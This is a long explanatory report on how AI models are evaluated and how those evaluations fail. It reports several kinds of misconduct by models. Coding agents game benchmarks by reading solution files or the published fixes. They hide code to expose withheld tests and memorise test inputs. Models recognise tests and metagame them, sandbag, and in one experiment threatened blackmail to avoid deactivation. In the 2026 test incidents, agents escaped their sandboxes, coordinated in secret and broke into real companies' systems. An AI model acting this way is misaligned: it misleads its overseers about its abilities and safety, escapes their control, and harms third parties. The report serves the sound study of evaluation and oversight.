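In their own test, Roth and colleagues put the solution and the grading tests in a folder that the agent could open, as if left there by mistake. Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of tasks. A general warning against unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open solution or test files reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them more often with the general warning (59.8%) than without it (47.7%), and still did so in 16.3% of tasks when the instructions named the forbidden folder.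 It is hard to call opening the files without a warning cheating, since the note in the folder described its contents but didn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user what it had read and offered to start again without it.

The studies also differ on how a task's difficulty affects cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy. Roth and colleagues found more cheating on hard tasks, and so did *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which ran eight models on 20 tasks. This may be because a model needs to understand an impossible task to cheat on it, whereas a shortcut on a solvable task saves more work when the task is hard.

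More capable models may also notice more shortcuts. *CheatBench* (2026) planted clues to the answers in tasks such as protein design and creative writing. Newer models found more of the clues than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and acted on more of those they found.

The clearest picture of change over time comes from Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They audited 3,810 successful runs for evidence that the agent had deliberately bypassed the task. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, they compared models from each company on tasks that all of that company's models in the comparison had passed:

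| Model | Passed tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

In many of the violations, the model read the correct fix in the project's stored history. The rise and later fall may partly reflect differences in the test set-ups, because the researchers hadn't given every model the same access to that history or to the internet. The models also passed different sets of tasks, but on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the rate still fell from 67% to 11%.

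*Coding or Cheating?* concludes from its runs of Claude Opus 4.8 that recent Claude models have overcome the reward hacking that users reported earlier. That conclusion seems premature, because an audit by the software company Cursor, cited by Luo and colleagues, found that the same model had looked up the published fix in 57% of 731 runs.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Reward hacking can make it hard to measure what a model is able to do. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In some tasks the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the withheld tests, and in another it extracted source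 code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depends on how it scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task without cheating, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Leaving out these attempts avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR's standard method is to count them as failures, but it does not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

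METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Those scores would be weaker evidence if cheating had also affected them.

The same problem can make a more honest model look less capable to someone who sees only the scores. In Luo and colleagues' comparison on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than the older Fable 5, but Fable 5 had passed 12 of those 13 by a confirmed violation.

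### Faulty and leaked tests

A benchmark can also give a wrong score when the model does nothing improper. Experts had already checked the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified once, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of 138 audited problems. The audit covered problems that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description had left out.

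That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole set. If no model could solve them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While reasoning about one of them, it recalled a detail from the software's release notes that the tests required but the description didn't mention. The problems come from public code that many AI developers use to train their models. When OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had been trained on more of the answers.

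OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation later in the year. Its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covers the 731 public tasks. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The two estimates are roughly compatible, because OpenAI also counts tasks whose tests are too weak.

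If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have passed some because weak tests accepted incomplete fixes, and others because it knew or looked up the expected answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

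### Withheld tests

The usual remedy is to withhold some tests from both the training process and the model. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, with visible tests of each feature and withheld tests that combined the features. For a database, one visible test might check joining two tables and another might check grouping results, while a withheld test requires both in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the withheld ones. At the 90th percentile of runs, this gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. Instead of a compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

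Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong because an honest programmer can also write features that work separately but fail together. In either case, the visible score overstates how well the program works.

A withheld test loses some of its value each time developers use it, even if nobody leaks a question. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, explains that statistical theory usually assumes fresh data for each analysis. In practice, people reuse the same withheld data and base their next choice on the last result.

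Suppose the shop has 400 withheld complaints, each with the correct answer "refund" or "refuse", and tells a contractor only the total score for each list of answers submitted. The contractor knows nothing about refunds and submits 100 lists of random guesses. The best list scores about 56%, only because it was selected from 100. The contractor can improve on this by reversing every list that scored below 50%, which brings the average to about 52%, and then taking the majority answer on each complaint. This works because each score contains a little information about the correct answers, and the majority vote combines it. The combined list scores about 65% on the withheld complaints but only 50% on new ones.

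Honest developers produce a similar effect without meaning to, because they keep the changes that raise the score and undo those that lower it. The shop can keep its withheld test useful for longer by using it only for important decisions, reporting a pass or a fail instead of an exact score, and including more complaints in it.

An outside body can also hold the test. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a voluntary programme that tests AI models on data their developers haven't seen, in a "sequestered" environment (NIST, 2026). This reduces the risk that test questions end up in the training data. The first three tasks concern image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, so the programme can't yet help the shop evaluate a refund agent. Developers could also still learn from repeated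 scores if they may enter again after each change.

Hiding the test from developers isn't enough if the model can reach it during the run, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tasks. Repairs to a benchmark can fail for the same reason. Luo and colleagues describe cases where blocking the route an agent had used to find the answer left another route open. So after each repair, they retry the old exploit, let agents attempt the task afresh and audit every new pass.

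### Fresh tests and tests kept in reserve

Fresh questions avoid both leaks and overuse. The shop gets plenty from its customers every day. If a clerk needs three minutes to judge each one, 400 take 20 hours. A new set may be easier or harder than the last, so the engineer should also run the old agent on it before concluding that the new agent has improved. For benchmark makers, a good programming task can take an expert far longer than three minutes to write. OpenAI nevertheless recommends tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing, because this avoids many of the faults in tasks taken from old software projects.

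Developers can also keep one kind of test out of training. In the retraining example, 120 of the 1,000 models were still faulty. If this test catches 80% of them and the developer discards the models that fail it, the faulty share drops from 12% to 2.7%. But retraining may have concealed the fault from similar tests too, for example if the model learned to recognise tests. If the second test catches only 20% of the 80 concealed faults and 80% of the other 40, the faulty share is 7.6%.

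The reserve test should therefore differ as much as possible from the one used in training, for the same reason that layers of testing should differ from each other. A developer can measure how much the tests overlap by training a model with a known fault against one test and seeing how much less often the others then catch the fault.

A clean result on the reserve test may mean that the system behaves well or that it has learned to hide its misconduct. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If later models show much less misconduct, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. It thinks traditional pre-release testing could not rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

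## When behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in use

A system that hides its misconduct behaves better in tests than in use, but a gap between the two can also have innocent causes. For example, customers may send the refund agent different messages from the ones the engineer wrote. The gap has a mathematical limit whatever its cause, as long as the model doesn't change.

### A limit on the gap

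Suppose the agent handles three kinds of message, and the engineer's test set contains too many easy ones:

| Kind of message | Share of the test | Share of real use | Agent's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary complaints | 90% | 70% | 0.1% |
| Long arguments | 8% | 25% | 2% |
| Messages in two languages | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The agent fails on 0.45% of test messages but 1.07% of real ones. The difference between the two columns of shares is an example of distribution shift, a mismatch between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use.

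The total variation distance measures the size of the shift. To calculate it, the engineer adds up the increases for the kinds of message that are more common in use than in tests. Long arguments gain 17 percentage points and messages in two languages gain 3, so the distance is 20 points, or 0.2. It is 0 when the two mixtures are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

The same calculation works for single inputs. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of input *x* in the test and *Q*(*x*) its probability in use, then

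distance = sum of [*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)] over every *x* that is more common in use

Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the model fails on *x*. The gap between the two failure rates is

rate in use − rate in test = sum of *f*(*x*) × [*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)] over every *x*

Inputs that are rarer in use add nothing positive to this sum, so leaving them out can't make it smaller. Replacing *f*(*x*) with 1 in the remaining terms can't make it smaller either, because no probability exceeds 1. The result is exactly the total variation distance. Swapping the test and real use gives the same limit in the other direction, so

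|rate in use − rate in test| ≤ total variation distance

The refund agent's gap of 0.62 points is far below the limit of 20. An agent would reach that limit if it failed on every long argument and every message in two languages, and on nothing else. Its failure rate would then be 10% in the test and 30% in use.

The derivation assumes that "failure" means the same thing in both settings, and that *x* includes everything the model reads, such as order records and replies from tools, not only the customer's message.

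Even a small distance can make a strong test result a poor guide to the failure rate in use. After 30,000 conversations without a failure, the shop can claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for conversations like those in the test. If the distance is only 1 point, the failure rate in use could still be about 1 in 100.

### What a detector shows about the distance

The shop can't measure the distance directly, because nearly every customer's message is unique. But it can get a lower limit from a detector, which is any person or program that labels inputs as tests or real use. The derivation also works with "the detector labels the input as a test" in place of "the model fails". So the distance is at least the share of tests that the detector labels as tests, minus the share of real inputs that it labels as tests.

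In OpenAI's study of replays, GPT-5.2 labelled records as tests far more often when they came from traditional evaluations than when they came from real conversations. The difference was at least 93.5 percentage points, so the distance between the two sets of records was at least that large. For evaluations like these, the limit on how much failure rates can differ between testing and use therefore rules out almost nothing, and a model that never failed in the evaluations could in principle fail in most real conversations.

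A detector that does badly doesn't show that the distance is small. GPT-5.2 could hardly tell replayed conversations from real ones, but a better detector might tell them apart. Suppose 1 in 1,000 real messages to the shop mentions a strike at the courier company and no test message does. On an equal mixture of test and real messages, a detector that uses only this clue is right 50.05% of the time. It would have to label nearly 4 million messages before anyone could distinguish its score from guessing. Yet if the agent mishandles every message about the strike, it fails ten times as often as the shop claimed. Counting the messages that mention the strike would reveal the difference after a few thousand messages, but only if someone thought to count them.

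The limit describes the worst case, so a large distance between the test and real use can be harmless. Someone who can add correctly in an exam hall can usually do so in a shop, even though the two places look nothing alike. The test result carries over if the model's failures don't depend on whatever differs between the test and real use, but training often doesn't determine whether they do.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

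For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kind of model many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the model's initial parameters. The copies scored almost equally on withheld examples from the same source as the training data, but their scores diverged under new conditions. Across 50 copies of an image classifier, accuracy varied more than ten times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. Scores also diverged among copies of a model that looked for eye disease in photographs of the retina when the pictures came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

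D'Amour and colleagues call the problem underspecification, because the training data don't determine which of many possible models the process will produce. They illustrate it with a simple model of an epidemic, in which the early growth rate is the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day and a recovery rate of 0.1 give the same early growth as rates of 0.5 and 0.3. The two epidemics look the same in the first weeks of case numbers, but left to run, the first infects about 94% of the population and the second about 68%.

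Adding more test cases of the same kind doesn't help distinguish models that behave alike in tests but differently in use, just as more case counts from the first weeks wouldn't distinguish two epidemics that start alike and later diverge. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests that target the conditions that matter in the application. The models they studied were much narrower than current language models, so the size of the effect may be different for language models, but the reasoning still applies because a test can't distinguish two models that behave the same on every case in it.

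A system can also learn the wrong goal and pursue it skilfully. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through randomly generated levels to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It still avoided the obstacles and monsters, so it could still play well. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so the training hadn't favoured the goal the researchers intended.

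An engineer who tested this agent on thousands of new levels with the coin in its usual place would have seen an excellent score. When the researchers moved the coin in a small percentage of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to collect it. The fix was easy, but only someone who already suspected that the coin's position mattered would have thought to try it. The refund agent could go wrong in the same way. If nearly every past customer who sent a photograph had a valid claim, the agent may have learned to approve any claim that includes one. The shop would then find out when customers started getting refunds by sending photographs of undamaged kettles.

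### Anthropic's advice on evaluations

Developers can remove some well-known differences between tests and use. In advice published on November 13, 2026, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that people often get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

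Suppose a customer keeps pressing the refund agent to accept a false claim. The agent gives in to the first message 1% of the time, and if it has held out so far, it gives in to the next four 3%, 5%, 7% and 9% of the time. The chance that it resists all five is

0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.93 × 0.91 ≈ 0.77

so a persistent customer succeeds 23% of the time, while a test of first messages reports 1%. If 60% of the agent's real replies come later than the first message, such a test also has a total variation distance of at least 60 points from real use.

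Anthropic also recommends measuring harm, not only refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores well on a refusal test, but it fails a person in crisis who needs support or directions to human help. Testing with the same inputs as real use would not fix this problem, because the test would still measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to define exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, and to count excessive refusals as well as harm.

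Ryan reports that results can also depend on minor choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended and the order of the answer options. Anthropic advises developers to document such settings, state the statistical uncertainty and check AI graders against human experts. Following this advice makes tests more like real use, but long conversations need someone to play the user, and simulated users make errors. A long, carefully graded conversation may still contain signs that it is a test.

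### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without behaving any differently. Researchers therefore need separate evidence for whether the model recognises the test, mentions it and changes its behaviour.

Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and conversation records from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The score was the chance that a model gave a randomly chosen test a higher rating than a randomly chosen real record, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A score of 0.83 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.42 between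 the test records and the real ones. Models and people did better on records of agents at work than on chats.

These models answered a direct question, so the study doesn't show how often they would think about tests unprompted. Developers look for signs of this in what models write. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. In June 2026 Anthropic reported significantly more such remarks from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models.

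Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses cases where it recognises a test without saying so. Researchers can sometimes detect these cases by examining the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that such methods indicated Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this in its reasoning. The figure is an estimate, because it depends on interpreting the internal activity correctly.

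To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to alter that recognition and observe the behaviour. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the internal activity associated with artificial scenarios. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. The result suggests that recognition improved the test scores somewhat, but not that the model behaved badly without it. Suppressing internal activity can have other effects, so part of the change may be unrelated to recognising tests.

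A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a task with a tempting shortcut, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 also cheated on almost no tasks in most of peralice's other test environments, yet it exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. A model that avoids traps it recognises would be expected to behave this way. But peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative and withdrew an earlier title that described the model as paranoid. The response to an explicit announcement also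 doesn't show that the model notices tests without being told.

In another experiment, researchers in India told ten models either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. The models had to choose between following a rule and expressing a value such as sympathy. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the models followed the rule more often when told of monitoring, by an average of about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. The models were mostly small or old. The researchers also worded each rule differently, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of a value from that of the wording.

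### When a test makes a model look worse

In a study published on November 3, 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI compared six models' results on a test of whether an agent respects warnings with the models' behaviour in similar situations from real use of Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it recognises a test.

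The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7% of the test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5% of the real runs. Their guess about what the test measured seems to have mattered more, as a model looking for malicious instructions hidden in the material may well ignore a genuine warning. The models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they correctly guessed that the aim was to respect warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought it was to resist hidden instructions.

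The comparison is limited because the researchers matched tests to real cases only approximately, and the runs in which the models guessed wrong may also have been harder in other ways. Still, a developer can't assume that the real failure rate is higher than the measured one.

Critics have made a related complaint about tests for scheming, where a model secretly works against its developers. In a 2025 report, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that many of these tests rely on anecdotes and lack control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* gives the example of an Anthropic experiment in which a model threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid deactivation. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options one by one. They argue that an extreme scenario shows what a model can do. That is a fair reason to run the experiment,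 but the result can't show how often a model would resort to blackmail in an office where it could email the manager instead.

### Metagaming

A model can become more likely to recognise tests during training even when nobody teaches it to. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that this happened during one stage of o3's training, when OpenAI was improving the model's abilities and had not yet begun safety training. The share of alignment test runs in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment tests. The model made no such remarks during tests of ability.

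Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied metagaming, a broader behaviour in the same model. They define it as reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario, whether or not the model concludes that it is in a test. For instance, a coding agent may reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its work. A model can also correctly conclude that it is in an alignment test but wrongly infer that obeying a dangerous instruction will be rewarded.

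Metagaming became more common during training on both kinds of test. In a test about falsifying a log, it rose while the length of the model's reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning probably doesn't explain the increase. Incentives seem to matter more. In another test, reasoning about the test increased during training when the researchers told the model that a score above a certain threshold would block its release, but not when a score below the threshold would block it.

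The researchers compared the model at the end of this stage with the released o3, which had also had alignment training:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9%, 2.7% | 95.2%, 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring low | 23.5%, 54.5% | 1.7%, 10.8% |
| Claiming to have done an impossible coding task | 62.1%, 58.3% | Not given |

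Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model now behaves well for good reasons or has stopped writing down its metagaming, even though the result for the log looks like a great success. Training directly against metagaming could create the same uncertainty, so a developer needs a reliable way to detect it before trying to remove it. The researchers are using the written examples to check new detection methods while models still produce them.

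Staff confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal Codex use, and in about 0.03% of the model's replies in a sample of ChatGPT use. These are minimum figures, because staff checked only what an automatic monitor had flagged. The low rates are somewhat reassuring, but if a model behaves well mainly because it expects someone to check, its behaviour in use will depend on whether it believes anyone is watching.

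### How much evidence is left

A simple calculation shows how recognition weakens a passed test. Suppose 5% of a company's models have a serious hidden tendency to misbehave. Well-behaved models pass an alignment test 95% of the time, and models with the tendency pass it 20% of the time. Among the models that pass, the share with the tendency is

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 1.1%

Suppose that half of the models with the tendency recognise the test and always behave well in it. Models with the tendency then pass 60% of the time, and the share rises to 3.2%. If all of them recognise the test, the share is 5.2%, slightly more than before the test, so a pass provides no reassurance. Zvi makes this point in *Anthropic Risk Report*, arguing that evaluation awareness weakens an alignment assessment much more if the model is dangerous. Well-behaved models that recognise tests weaken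 the evidence little, because they would have passed anyway.

The report he discusses, which Anthropic published on August 14, 2026, covers the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company acknowledges its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. The company also warns that models could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, in tests of dangerous abilities. A model might do this because a person told it to, or to improve its chances of release.

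The report's central claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to misbehave without leaving evidence that monitoring would catch. The evidence is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions. Zvi agrees for now but objects that much of this evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with covert capabilities might recognise. According to the report, many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

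Anthropic responds by making its tests more realistic and by keeping arguments that don't depend on them, such as those based on monitoring models in use. Monitoring partly avoids the problem because it covers real actions, but a model may also recognise which of its actions someone can see.

Outside reviewers have reached similar conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed with much of it, but thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment hadn't caught, which suggests there may be more. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers current assessments acceptable mainly because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The researcher is unsure if the same methods could reliably catch a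 misaligned model a year later, when release decisions may depend much more on the assessment.

### The case that nobody can rehearse

Some writers go further and argue that tests can't settle the most important case at all. Nick Bostrom set out a version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he described a "treacherous turn": an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the idea in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument has five premises:

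1. With enough ability and access, an AI system could take control of its situation and stop people from correcting it.
2. Testers can't put a system in that position without making the danger real, so each test either gives it less power or only imitates the situation.
3. A system able to use such an opportunity can probably tell a real one from an imitation.
4. Good behaviour in every test is compatible with many goals, including some that the system would pursue only once nobody could stop it.
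5. If it does pursue such a goal, people get no chance to repair the fault and try again.

It follows that no number of passed tests can establish how the system will behave in the decisive case.

Bostrom's main contribution is to the fourth premise. A clever enough system with unwelcome goals has a reason to cooperate while people can still modify it or switch it off. Developers would therefore see more intelligent systems behave better whether or not the systems' goals were welcome. He also describes a change in behaviour that needs no deception, in which a system that wants to please its owner may do so by ordinary means until it can manipulate the owner's brain directly. The CoinRun agent is a harmless example of this pattern, since its goal matched the researchers' until the coin moved.

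Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on the second and fifth premises. They compare the problem to that of a space probe, whose engineers can test every part on the ground but can't retrieve the probe when something unexpected fails in flight. A developer may not know when a system has reached the dangerous level. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has no more.

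The limit on the gap doesn't help when a failure is very rare but very harmful. If a real opportunity to take control arises once in a billion runs and never in a test, it adds only a billionth to the total variation distance. The model can take that opportunity every time without noticeably changing its failure rate, yet that one failure could do more harm than all the ordinary failures combined.

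The argument concludes only that tests can't rule out a disaster, not that one is likely, though some of its supporters believe it shows more. Yudkowsky and Soares do think a disaster is likely, but that requires the further claim that current training methods will almost certainly produce systems with goals people wouldn't accept. The third premise is also only probable, and critics have challenged several of the others.

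### Replies to the argument

One reply is that abilities will grow gradually, so weaker systems will try to take control and fail before any system can do it reliably, and developers will learn from those attempts. Recent incidents partly support this, since models have cheated clumsily and broken out of sandboxes without hiding it well. Gradual release also helps. If each widening of access shifts the distribution of inputs by at most 1 percentage point of total variation, a fixed model's failure rate can rise by at most 1 percentage point above the rate just measured. But that increase is far too large when a single failure is irreversible, and the limit no longer applies if the developer retrains the model between stages.

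The reply also assumes that weaker systems will try to take control. A system that cares only about taking control and gets one attempt might have a 5% chance of success now and a 90% chance later. Waiting gives it better odds if its chance of surviving unchanged until then is more than 5/90, or about 6%. A system that expects to be replaced soon by a model with different goals has more reason to act early. Developers replace their models often, which makes early attempts more likely, unless a system expects its successor to share its goals. Early attempts also protect people only if developers respond well to them. Retraining a system until the attempts stop may leave one that still seeks control but hides it.

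Others reply that tests can become realistic enough to fool the system. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the tool's artificial conversations harder to recognise, and the company now builds some tests from real internal transcripts. These methods make tests more like ordinary use, but they work less well for simulating an opportunity to take control, because there are no real examples to copy. According to Infobae, OpenAI also found that a setting which seems real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next, for example because replies from simulated tools are inconsistent. A system able to take control of real infrastructure could presumably also check whether the infrastructure was real.

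Developers could also hide tests among a system's real tasks, so that it can never be sure whether an opportunity to misbehave is genuine. Even a system with bad goals might then behave well, if mistaking a test for a real opportunity had serious enough consequences for it. This protection depends on the system remaining uncertain, and its good behaviour under those conditions is little evidence of what it would do once it was no longer uncertain.

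If researchers could read a system's goals from its internal activity, they might not need to stage the decisive case and wait for the system to act. The work on Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview is an early step, since it found internal signs that the models recognised tests even when they hadn't written this down. But detecting that a model suspects a test is much easier than finding out what it would do with real power, and researchers may not know what to look for inside a model that hasn't yet formed a plan for using that power.

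The methods also need testing. Researchers can train a model to have a known bad goal and see if their tools find it, but a goal that arises by itself in a more capable system may look different. As a simpler check in its own audits, Anthropic chose its main examples from runs in which the model hadn't mentioned being tested, but acknowledged that this was far from enough.

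## When the test itself does harm

Suppose the shop tests its refund agent in a virtual environment, on copies of old orders, and an engineer connects the live payment tool by mistake. The agent behaves as it did in earlier tests, but its wrong decisions now send money to real customers. In 2026 several organisations that test AI models discovered broadly similar accidents. Most happened in tests of hacking ability, where an action that reaches outside the test environment can damage someone else's computers.

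### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. One test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they got around both restrictions and looked for the answers on other companies' systems. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this.

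The agents ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Fortune (2026) counts four other affected services. In an independent investigation, METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board.

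In many cases the attack couldn't have raised the agents' scores, because they had found the right answer days earlier and OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they got it. But the agents had read that the published version does check this.

The hardest tasks caused most of the trouble. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Tasks from this group made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved.

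OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. One of its teams noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert followed on June 27, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The people leading the response didn't know about the message board. Security staff rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20.

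### Tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. In each test, the model had to find a secret on a fictional network. The prompt told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

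In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of that company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran, and it then entered a security company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic could initially reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

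The search missed a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for an outside review, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In July Anthropic had said that the models attacked real systems because they took them for part of the exercise. After the longer investigation, it now thinks that their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript with clearer signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

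In a similar accident at Irregular, OpenAI's models broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company. OpenAI attributes this to a configuration mistake in a test that Irregular had meant to isolate. A source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) gave a different account, saying that the test had internet access to make it realistic and that the companies hadn't fully agreed on the procedures. Both accounts could be true if each company had a different test in mind.

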